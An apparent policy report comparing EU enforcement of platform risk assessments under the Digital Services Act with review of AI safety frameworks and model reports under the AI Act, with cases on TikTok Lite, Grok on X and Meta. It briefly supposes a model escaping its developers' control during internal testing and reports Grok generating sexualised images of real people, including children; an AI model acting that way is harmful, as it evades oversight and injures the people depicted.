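# The EU's review of platform risk assessments as a precedent for judging AI safety frameworks

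## What EU law asks of large platforms and of AI developers

Two European Union laws require technology companies to assess the risks that their products create for the public and report the results to a regulator. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 applies to online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The AI Act of 2024 includes rules for developers of the most capable AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is the regulator for both the largest online services and these developers.

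The Commission has been reviewing platforms' risk assessments under the Digital Services Act (DSA) since 2023, but it has only been able to enforce the AI Act against model developers since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described DSA enforcement as the closest precedent for how the Commission might use its new powers. How useful that precedent is depends first on what each law requires companies to do and document.

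### Which services fall under the DSA's risk rules

Online platforms of all sizes have some duties under the DSA, but only the largest must assess the risks they pose to society. These are platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population (Council of the EU, 2022). The DSA names very large online platforms and very large online search engines separately but gives them the same duties on risk, so "very large platform" here refers to either.

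A service that reaches 45 million users comes under these rules only if the Commission adopts a decision designating it, normally based on the user numbers the company reports. If the company withholds those numbers, the Commission may use any other information it has, after giving the company ten working days to respond. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of its decision. If the service then stays below 45 million users for a whole year, the Commission must end the designation, as it did in May 2025 with the pornography site Stripchat.

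The European Commission's list, updated on 6 November 2026, contains 28 services. YouTube is the largest, with 416.6 million monthly users. The others include social networks such as Facebook, TikTok and X; marketplaces such as Amazon and Temu; app stores; Wikipedia; and several pornography sites. The newest entries are Reddit, the games platform Roblox and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, all of which the Commission designated on 31 August 2026. It classed ChatGPT, which has 159.1 million monthly users, as a search engine. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

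### The DSA's yearly cycle

**Assessment.** The cycle starts with Article 34, under which a very large platform must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks in the EU. EU lawmakers did not define "systemic risk" in the DSA. They described where such risks come from, namely "the design or functioning of their service and its related systems" or the use that people make of it, and then listed four groups of risk that every assessment must include:

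1. the spread of illegal content through the service;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

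The Commission's early investigations show some of what falls under these headings. *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* (Jóźwiak, 2024) describes the cases that the Commission had opened by November 2024. The investigation of the marketplace AliExpress looked into the sale of medicines and food supplements that could endanger buyers' health, and into banned products that came back on sale. The first TikTok case concerned addictive design and "rabbit holes", in which the service leads a user from one harmful video to the next. The concerns about X included hate speech and effects on elections.

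Even with such examples, the concept is not clearly defined. Jóźwiak, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, called it elusive and pointed out that the platforms were the first to interpret it. That gave them a chance to set the benchmark for everyone else, and some observers feared they would focus on risks that did not threaten their business models.

Article 34 does limit that freedom somewhat, by naming parts of the service that the company has to examine as possible causes of risk:

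- its recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees) and other relevant algorithms;
- its content moderation;
- its terms and conditions, and how it enforces them;
- its systems for selecting and showing advertisements;
- its practices with data.

A social network must therefore examine whether its own recommender system helps spread the hate speech that users post. It must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service, for instance through fake accounts or automated tools, and differences between regions and languages. The assessment must be specific to the service and proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks.

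The company must complete its first assessment by the day the duties begin and a new one at least once a year after that. It must also complete an additional assessment before deploying any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request.

**Mitigation.** Article 35 requires the company to put in place "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It lists eleven kinds of measure as examples, including redesigning a feature, testing and adjusting an algorithm, improving content moderation, checking users' ages and labelling deepfakes. None of them is compulsory in every case. The company chooses its measures but must consider their side effects on fundamental rights, since removing too much content can also do harm. A reviewer must judge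 whether the measures suit the particular risks, because there is no fixed checklist.

Article 37 of the DSA requires large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers compliance with risk assessment and all the other due-diligence duties in the DSA's third chapter, as well as any commitments the company has made under the DSA's voluntary codes of conduct.

The rules try to keep the auditor independent of the company that pays it. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions.

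The auditor ends with an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor must add recommendations and a timetable, and the platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report. The platform may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe what it has done instead.

Article 41 also requires each very large platform to have a compliance department that is independent of its business operations. The head of that department reports directly to the company's management body, which must review its approach to these risks at least once a year.

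**Delivery and publication.** Under Article 42, the company must send the Commission four documents, each as soon as it is complete: the report on the results of its risk assessment, an account of its mitigation measures, the audit report and, where there is one, the audit implementation report. It must also send a copy of each to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority in the EU country where the company has its main establishment. The company must publish the documents within three months of receiving the audit report.

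The public version may also be shorter, because a company may remove information that is confidential or that would expose weaknesses in its service's security, undermine public security or harm users. The Commission still receives the complete text, with a statement of reasons for the removals. In its guidance, the Commission asks for reasons tied to specific passages, does not accept generic claims, and does not allow a company to declare a whole risk assessment report confidential.

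The Commission designated the first group of platforms on 25 April 2023, and their duties began on 25 August 2023. The first audits were due a year later, and the platforms had to publish their reports by 25 November 2024. Jóźwiak noted that until then only the Commission and the national authorities could read the reports. The 2023 assessments could therefore be about fifteen months old before any outside researcher saw them. On the same timetable, OpenAI would have until about April 2028 to publish its first report on ChatGPT.

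### AI models with systemic risk

The relevant part of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their own products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the market is its provider. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the basic duties of all providers as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties.

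A general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways under Article 51, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Either technical evaluation shows that the model has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission may decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel.

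In practice, the first test is how much computation was used to train the model. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, or single arithmetic steps. A provider whose model passes this threshold can still argue that the model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can change the criteria as technology develops.

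This presumption does not depend on the number of users, which determines whether a platform counts as very large under the DSA. A developer can therefore come under the rules before any member of the public has used its model, and it must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing a model the presumption covers.

The threshold may not stay selective for long. In July 2025 the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. In their statement, which accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or otherwise limit the rules to the most advanced models. This matters to reviewers, who can read documents from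 ten companies more closely than documents from hundreds.

Unlike the DSA, the AI Act formally defines systemic risk, in Article 3(65). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition, under which the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", that is, through the businesses and products that build on the model.

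Article 55, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. In adversarial testing, testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. The remaining duties are to track and report serious incidents and to provide adequate cybersecurity.

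That is nearly all the guidance the article gives. It has no list of design factors like the DSA's, and it does not require the provider to set out its assessment in a report. The details come from a separate document that companies can choose whether to sign.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

This document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"). Independent experts drafted it over several rounds, with comments from AI companies, civil society and other specialists, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool with three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

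The Commission and the AI Board, where the EU's member states are represented, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show in another way that it meets them.

Most of the leading Western developers have signed. The Commission's current list has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. That is fewer than the roughly 26 first signatories Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews on 1 August 2025. The Commission does not explain the difference, though it warns that new signatures can take time to appear. Many of the 21 are small firms or specialised developers for whom the safety chapter may never matter.

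Elon Musk's AI company xAI is listed separately because it signed the safety and security chapter but not the other two. It is in the same position as a full signatory for the review of safety documents. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list.

Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) confirmed at the end of July 2026 that Meta had still not signed, and its name is missing from the Commission's list. Reports that Meta has accepted an EU code on AI are easy to misread. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) is about a different code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content and does not address catastrophic risks.

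Meta's position may soon matter in practice. On 30 November 2026 the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the coming EU release of its AI agent Muse (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*, Cyprus News Agency). If the model behind Muse carries systemic risk as the Act defines it, the Commission will have to judge a major developer that has not promised to use the Code's methods or documents.

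Several companies now answer to the Commission under both laws. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each run at least one very large platform and have also signed the Code. Meta runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it has submitted risk assessments under the DSA, but it has not signed the Code.

### Framework and Model Report

A company that signs the safety and security chapter promises to write two kinds of document. The Safety and Security Framework ("Framework") describes how the company assesses and manages systemic risk across its models. The Safety and Security Model Report ("Model Report") applies the Framework to one model and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable.

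To take a simplified example, a company might state in its Framework that any model able to give a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon needs certain safeguards before release. In the Model Report on its next model, it would describe the tests it ran for this ability, their results, the safeguards it put in place and why it decided to release the model. A reader would need both documents to see whether the company had applied an excellent Framework badly or followed a poor one exactly.

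The chapter also fixes the order of the work. The company identifies the systemic risks of the model, analyses each of them, and decides whether they are acceptable by criteria that it has set out in its Framework. If they are not, it must add safeguards and go through the steps again before it proceeds. Four risks are always on the agenda:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
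- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The company must look for other systemic risks as well, for example to fundamental rights or public health.

The deadlines depend on when models are released, not on the calendar year. A company has to finish its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. At least every twelve months from the release, the company must reassess whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. A serious incident or a major change in how the company develops models can require an earlier reassessment.

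The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, it may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must immediately send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The company must generally supply an updated report every six months for its most capable models. It must also update a report whenever something seriously undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, such as a jump in the model's abilities.

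Outsiders see much less. Under the Code, companies need to publish only summaries of the two documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may first remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A very large platform, by contrast, publishes its whole report except for passages it can justify removing. Researchers and campaign groups have been able to check the Commission's work on platforms against those reports, but with AI models they will often have to rely on the AI Office having read the full text carefully.

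### When the AI rules took effect

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission could not enforce these duties in the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the AI Act, did not change these dates.

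According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent the first year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them, which are informal exchanges about their safety practices. It intends to continue these dialogues and prefers to try them before using its formal powers. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team.

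### The documents and their reviewers side by side

A very large platform describes its method and its findings in the same report, while an AI developer that follows the Code describes them in two separate documents.

| | Risk assessment report | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | DSA, Articles 34 and 42 | AI Act, Article 55, by way of the Code | AI Act, Article 55, by way of the Code |
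| Subject | One very large platform | The company's approach to all its models with systemic risk | Usually one model |
| First deadline | On completion of the first assessment, which is due four months after notice of designation | Two weeks before the model goes on the market, or earlier | The day the model goes on the market |
| Renewal | Every year, and before critical new functions | Reassessment at least every 12 months | Generally every six months for the most capable models, and after major changes |
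| Public version | Full text without justified redactions | Summary, where necessary | Summary, where necessary |
| Outside check | Yearly independent audit | No compulsory audit | Independent experts test the model, with exceptions |
| Reviewer | European Commission, with a copy to the national coordinator | AI Office, within the Commission | AI Office, within the Commission |

The Commission has been reviewing the documents in the first column for several years. Which of its review methods can the AI Office use on a Framework or a Model Report?

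## Checking that an assessment was made before launch

Before judging the quality of a risk assessment, a reviewer has to establish that the company made one and did so before exposing the public to the risk. This is easy for the yearly assessments under the DSA, because the platform and the Commission both know the deadline. New features are harder to check, since a company can launch one at any time.

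### Who decides which features are critical

Article 34 requires a platform to make an extra assessment before deploying a function likely to have a critical impact on risk. According to the European Commission's press release *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), the platform must also send the Commission a report on that assessment before the launch, so the Commission can begin its check by looking for the report in its own files.

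The word "critical" causes difficulty because the DSA does not define it. The duty is narrower than Jóźwiak's summary, which covered any new function likely to affect the risks and would require a social network to do a new assessment for almost every change to its recommender system. The wording also leaves the first decision to the company. A platform does not need the Commission's permission to launch a feature, and if it decides that the impact will not be critical, it has no report to send. The Commission may disagree, but only after it learns about the feature, and by then people may already be using it.

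### TikTok Lite

TikTok Lite is the clearest case so far of a launch without a risk assessment report. In April 2024 TikTok released this separate, smaller version of its app in France and Spain. It included a rewards programme that let users aged 18 and over earn points by watching videos, liking content, following creators and inviting friends, then exchange them for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins for tipping creators. The Commission was concerned that the programme might be addictive, particularly for minors, despite the age limit.

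On 17 April 2024 the Commission asked TikTok for its risk assessment of the new app. *Commission asks TikTok for more details on risk assessment*, a copy of the press release from the Spanish documentation centre CDE Almería, gives deadlines of 24 hours for the assessment and 26 April for other information. TikTok should have finished the assessment before the launch, so a day should have been enough to send it, though not to write a serious one from scratch.

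TikTok missed the deadline. On Monday 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and repeated its demand, this time in a legally binding decision. The news agency Agence Europe reported in *TikTok lambasted for second time by EU* that this was the first time the Commission had used such a decision to request information under the DSA. A senior official told the agency that TikTok had provided no documents.

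The new deadlines were again short. TikTok had until 23 April to submit the report and until 3 May to supply the other information, according to European Interest, a news site. If it did not reply, it risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover, and further penalties for each day of delay.

The Commission also announced on 22 April that it intended to suspend the rewards programme throughout the EU until it had assessed the programme's safety. This would have been an interim measure, which the Commission can impose before deciding whether a company broke the law. According to CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok*, TikTok had until 24 April to argue against the suspension. TikTok itself suspended the programme that day, one week after the first request.

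The case ended on 5 August 2024. TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. The Commission made both promises binding, so breaking either would breach the DSA and could lead to a fine. This was the first DSA case the Commission closed, and it took 105 days.

The missing report helps explain that speed, but the feature was also easy to give up because it was a few weeks old, available in two countries and separate from TikTok's main app. A company would probably fight much harder to keep a feature its business depended on. The Commission accepted commitments instead of finding a breach, so it never had to rule on whether the programme's likely impact was "critical", and other platforms have no decision from this case to guide them.

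### Grok on X

The Commission's case against the social network X began before X had built the chatbot Grok into its service. On 18 December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation that covered illegal content, recommender systems, deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. It issued preliminary findings in July 2024, and on 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million over the last three subjects. The investigation into illegal content and recommender systems remained open.

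IT-Online, a South African news site that reprinted the Commission's later announcement on Grok, reports that from 2024 X added Grok to its platform, for instance to let users generate text and images and to supply context for posts. It also reports that on 19 September 2025 the Commission sent X a request for information about Grok, with questions about antisemitic content the chatbot had produced in the middle of that year.

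In late 2025 and early 2026, users discovered that Grok would alter photographs of real people on request, including to undress children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that circulated on X.

The Commission opened a new investigation into X on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok in its service. It also covers whether X sent the Commission a separate risk assessment report before deploying the Grok functions that had a critical impact on X's risks. The Commission also extended its 2023 investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender system.

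X's published reports give some reason to doubt that it assessed Grok before launch. According to Vergnolle, X has produced three annual reports, and none mentioned Grok. The first was due in August 2023, before X began deploying Grok, so only the later two can count against X. X could also have sent the Commission a separate report on Grok that outsiders have not seen, although it would then be odd to leave Grok out of the annual assessment.

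X might argue that its risk assessment did not have to cover Grok because Grok is a different service. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024) gave some support to a version of this argument in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*. They thought that a chatbot offered on a platform for individual conversations would in principle fall outside the DSA rules for the main service. They found the position less clear for generative AI tools embedded in a platform, and noted that the AI Act places embedded AI systems under the DSA's risk rules.

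Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok. She concluded that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a "related system" under Article 34. Her reading seems the stronger one for the functions at issue, since a user could create an image with Grok and then spread it on X. She wants the Commission to use the case to define "related system", so that platforms cannot choose to leave integrated services out of their assessments.

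The Commission had not announced a result in its Grok investigation by early December 2026. Its enforcement list, updated on 6 November, contains no step after the opening of that investigation, and Vergnolle was still describing the case as pending on 3 December. The list records that the Commission accepted an action plan from X in July 2026, but such a plan follows a non-compliance decision, and the only such decision against X, from December 2025, concerned other matters. The Commission had warned in January that it could impose interim measures if X did not make meaningful adjustments, but the list contains no such measures.

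The Grok investigation has lasted about three times as long as the whole TikTok Lite case, without even preliminary findings. The Commission has not explained the difference, but a likely reason is that X added Grok to its service bit by bit over about two years. TikTok Lite had a launch date, and TikTok could switch off its rewards programme without touching anything else. To prove that an assessment was missing for Grok, the Commission has to work out which of the Grok additions were likely to have a critical impact and when X deployed each one.

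### When the AI documents are due

The Code of Practice leaves an AI developer less room to argue about whether it needed a document. A signatory must produce a Model Report for every new model with systemic risk and doesn't first have to judge whether the launch is "critical". The computation threshold will usually determine whether a model counts as having systemic risk. The deadlines for the Framework and the Model Report in four common situations are as follows.

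| Situation | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| A signatory has notified the Commission of a model it is still developing | Due within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release | Not yet due |
| A signatory releases the model | Already in place; the company must reassess it within 12 months | Due on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim version at once |
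| A signatory uses a model only for its own research | In place if the company has other models that require one | Not due |
| A company that has not signed the Code releases a model | Not required | Not required, though the company must still assess the risks |

When a company uses the allowance for late delivery, the reviewer should look for the interim version on the day of release, because the date of the full report shows only when the company finished writing it. To learn whether the tests came before the decision to release, the AI Office would need dated test results or a record of the decision.

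When a company changes a model that is already on the market, it is the first to judge whether the change is serious enough to require an updated Model Report, just as a platform is the first to judge whether a function is "critical". The six-monthly updates for the most capable models limit the damage from a wrong judgement, since the AI Office will at least notice if an update does not arrive.

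These deadlines mostly do not apply to models that a company uses only internally. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as reproduced in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that providers' duties also do not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

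This gap matters more for AI than for platforms. An AI model could escape its developers' control or carry out a cyberattack while they were still testing it, whereas a rewards programme that TikTok tested only on its own staff could not addict the public. Loss of control and cyberattacks are among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to consider. The AI Office may know that such a model exists, because the company has to notify the Commission during development. It would also have the company's Framework, but it would not see the results for that model until the company submitted the Model Report at release.

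For a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, the AI Office cannot treat a missing Framework or Model Report as a breach. It will have to ask the company what assessment it made and when, and decide whether the answer satisfies Article 55.

Some launches will require a document under each law. Once the DSA's extra duties apply to ChatGPT in January 2027, OpenAI will have to consider whether each new model it adds to the service is likely to have a critical impact on ChatGPT's risks. If so, it will have to give the Commission a DSA assessment before the launch, as well as a Model Report. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata pointed out that the AI Office belongs to the same Commission department that enforces the DSA, so the two teams could compare their files. If a Model Report described a major new ability and there was no DSA assessment, that would be a good reason to ask for one.

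### Why a missing report is easy to prove

When a report is missing, the Commission has to show that the company had a duty to write one and did not deliver it on time. It does not have to measure how addictive a feature is or find people it harmed. The company cannot fix the breach by writing a good assessment later, because the law required it before launch. Its main remaining defence is that the duty never applied, which is why the scope of X's service and the meaning of "critical" matter so much in the Grok case.

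Cases about an inadequate assessment take much longer. The Commission opened its first TikTok case, which covered "rabbit holes", on 19 February 2024, two months before the one on TikTok Lite. It published its preliminary findings on rabbit holes 991 days later, on 6 November 2026. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes these findings. The Commission's provisional view was that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommender system creates or worsens the risk. The case was broader than the one on TikTok Lite, but the Commission also had to examine the content of an assessment and explain what was wrong with it.

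A company can pass the first check with a poor report. Vergnolle found that in one report X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item". An AI developer could likewise deliver a Model Report on the day of release after running weak tests or overlooking a serious risk.

Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram are a longer-running example. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements, and that risk remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. The Commission nevertheless provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed how severe or probable the risk was, and had given too little attention to tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as advertisements in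 which AI-generated public figures appear to have made money from an investment.

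## Reading the platform reports: why reviewers called them generic

The Commission decides in private whether each company really assessed its risks, and mostly makes its views known through investigations. The public therefore learns about the quality of the reports largely from campaign groups and researchers, who have been reading the published versions since late 2024. Most of them found the reports too general to show whether a platform was dealing with its risks.

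### The first publication

According to *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024), 19 of the 25 designated services published their first risk assessment reports between 22 November and 4 December 2024. Services that the Commission designated later, such as Temu, Shein and Pornhub, had later deadlines.

Most of the reports covered September 2022 to August 2023, so they were already more than a year old. Booking.com, Zalando and Pinterest also published their reports for the following year. Meta, AliExpress and Wikipedia published only the newer reports, so anyone who compared Facebook with TikTok that December was comparing assessments made a year apart. The platforms may have understood the rule differently. A Commission representative later said at a workshop that the Commission expected platforms to publish their most recent assessment.

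The reports also differed in length. Those on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X were about 90 pages each, while Snapchat's was over 200 and LinkedIn's was under 40. Google covered YouTube, its search engine and several other services in a single document.

### Who read the reports

The first detailed reading came within weeks. In *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, Bernard (2024), a policy analyst who used to lead a content moderation team, noted what he had learned from each of five reports and what was missing. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group (2025), an informal coalition of campaign organisations, academics and technologists, published its *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* in March.

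In the same month, Reich and Calabrese's *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes* (2025) examined how six services had dealt with risks to elections and public debate. The Knight Georgetown Institute published a short overview, *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), in May.

Three later studies looked at more than one round. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy, returned to elections and public debate. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, concentrated on fundamental rights. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compared how social media companies define and score risk.

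| Reading | Services | Reports | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X | First published | Much more about mitigation measures than about the risks themselves |
| DSA Civil Society Coordination Group | The same five and Google Search | First published | Little on product design, and claims that readers cannot verify |
| Reich and Calabrese | The same six | First published | Narrow focus on election disinformation, with little data on what works |
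| Knight Georgetown Institute | Overview, with examples from five services | First published | A step towards transparency, but weak on design and metrics |
| *From First to Second Iteration* | The same six and LinkedIn | Published in November 2025 | No substantive progress |
| ECNL | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 2023 to 2025 | Better structure, but no meaningful improvement in content |
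| Watolla | Social media platforms | First two rounds | Methods too different for easy comparison |

The seven reviews agree closely, but they are not all independent of one another. The Coordination Group's brief drew on ECNL's review of the first round, and Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy were responsible for both election studies. Most of the reviewers also campaign for stricter enforcement.

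The reviewers concentrated on the same few social networks and Google services, so their findings reveal little about marketplaces, app stores or travel sites. Pornography sites have had some attention. McGrady (2026) reported in *EU Group Says Porn VLOPs Fall Short in Risk Assessments* that a civil society group found fault with the three largest.

### Reports that could describe another service

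The clearest example of generic writing is Meta's report on Instagram, which Bernard found essentially word-for-word identical to the Facebook report. Many of the differences came from Facebook's Groups feature, which Instagram does not have. Yet Instagram's users are younger and influencers play a larger role there, so its risks should differ.

Meta's reports hardly explain how Instagram's risks differ from Facebook's, and *From First to Second Iteration* described the next pair of reports as nearly identical again. In Meta's defense, the two services share most of their rules and safeguards, and the company seems to have scored them separately, since the ratings differ in 3 of the 19 "problem areas" it defined.

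Meta's method helps explain the sameness. Most of the 19 problem areas match one or more of its Community Standards, which are its rules for users. The company derived 122 risks from these areas. Bernard objected that this approach favours risks Meta already has rules against, which makes Meta likely to conclude that it is already managing them. He thought the report left out or barely mentioned excessive use, loss of sleep and beauty filters, none of which requires a user to break a rule.

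The ratings are also hard to interpret. Platforms usually estimate an inherent risk, before any safeguards, and a residual risk, after them. Google conceded that its estimates of inherent risk are theoretical and imprecise, because it has never run its services without safeguards. For residual risk, ECNL gives the example of TikTok's 2025 report, which rated the risk to fundamental rights as "medium" but did not explain which rights were most affected or how severe and likely the effects were. A reader cannot tell whether TikTok was mainly worried about wrongly deleted posts, discrimination or privacy.

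Readers also can't easily compare that rating with another company's. Watolla found that Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google discloses no scale. Some scales also run in opposite directions. Facebook rated the risk of child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before safeguards and tier 2 after them, so a lower number means lower risk, but X uses tier 1 for the most serious remaining risks.

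Reviewers also looked for differences between EU countries and languages, which Article 34 requires platforms to consider. TikTok wrote that it takes local risks and linguistic differences into account, but ECNL found nothing in the report showing which risks these were. Such details matter because moderation can vary by language. X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages, according to transparency figures it publishes separately.

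### Safeguards without results

All the reports list many mitigation measures. Reviewers' most consistent complaint is that companies rarely show whether they work, although Article 35 requires the measures to be effective.

TikTok, for example, cited the number of posts it had removed before anyone reported them as evidence that its moderation worked. ECNL pointed out that this figure means little unless one also knows how much illegal content was on the service, how much of it TikTok missed and how many removals were mistakes. A rising number could mean moderation had improved or there was more illegal content to find.

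In its 2025 report, X concluded from user appeals that the labels it uses to limit how many people see a post were about 99% accurate. Users appealed about 2% of these labels, and X reversed its decision in 1% of the appeals. But the figure covers only decisions that someone challenged. It also relates to a single measure and does not show how many harmful posts never received a label.

ECNL's own use of appeals data also needs careful reading. It cites transparency figures showing that YouTube received 483,750 complaints about moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 and reversed 247,357 of those decisions, or 51%. TikTok reversed about 43%, although it reported that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. These figures do not show that half of all removals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The two TikTok figures could both be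 correct, but a serious risk assessment would have explained how they fit together, and ECNL found no such explanation in either company's report.

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group set out what better evidence would look like. For each measure, it wants a company to estimate the effect on at least one of three things:

- **scale**, or how many people encounter the harmful material and how often;
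- **cause**, or how many of those encounters result from the platform's recommendations and not from the user's own choice;
- **nature**, or how harmful each encounter is and whether vulnerable people have more of them.

The group would also want to know how many teenagers use a tool for limiting their screen time, how long they spend on the service and whether the tool reduces unwanted use. TikTok's first report described such a tool but gave none of this information. According to the Knight Georgetown Institute, documents from US litigation show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to have little effect on harmful use by minors.

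### Misuse by others and the design of the product

The reviewers found that most companies wrote mainly about people who misuse their services, although Article 34 also covers how the services are designed. In its Facebook report, Meta described risks as arising when users break its rules. X wrote of "bad actors" who exploit its platform as they exploit other platforms. Misuse is a real problem, but a report that concentrates on it gives the company little reason to question its own product.

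X's first report shows a particularly clear mismatch between a risk and its safeguard. The company acknowledged that heavy use of social media may increase the risk of depression, anxiety and self-harm. The safeguard it cited was a rule against posts that promote suicide or self-harm. That rule may protect people from certain posts, but, as the Coordination Group noted, it does almost nothing about heavy use.

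The Coordination Group found a similar gap in TikTok's first report. TikTok wrote that it varied the videos it recommended to younger users to avoid showing them repetitive content. It did not examine whether its recommender system was drawing them into "rabbit holes", although outside researchers had already documented the problem. The Commission reached a similar conclusion in its preliminary findings on TikTok in November 2026, about 20 months after the group published its brief. Isola describes the Commission's concern about repeated recommendations of videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. TikTok can still contest these findings, but they suggest that outside readers can identify a serious weakness from the public text alone.

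Snapchat's report had seven pages on physical and mental well-being, mostly about harmful content. The Knight Georgetown Institute found no consideration of Quick Add, a feature that had recommended adults to minors as possible contacts. Such recommendations could put minors at risk even on a well-moderated service, because no one has to post anything illegal.

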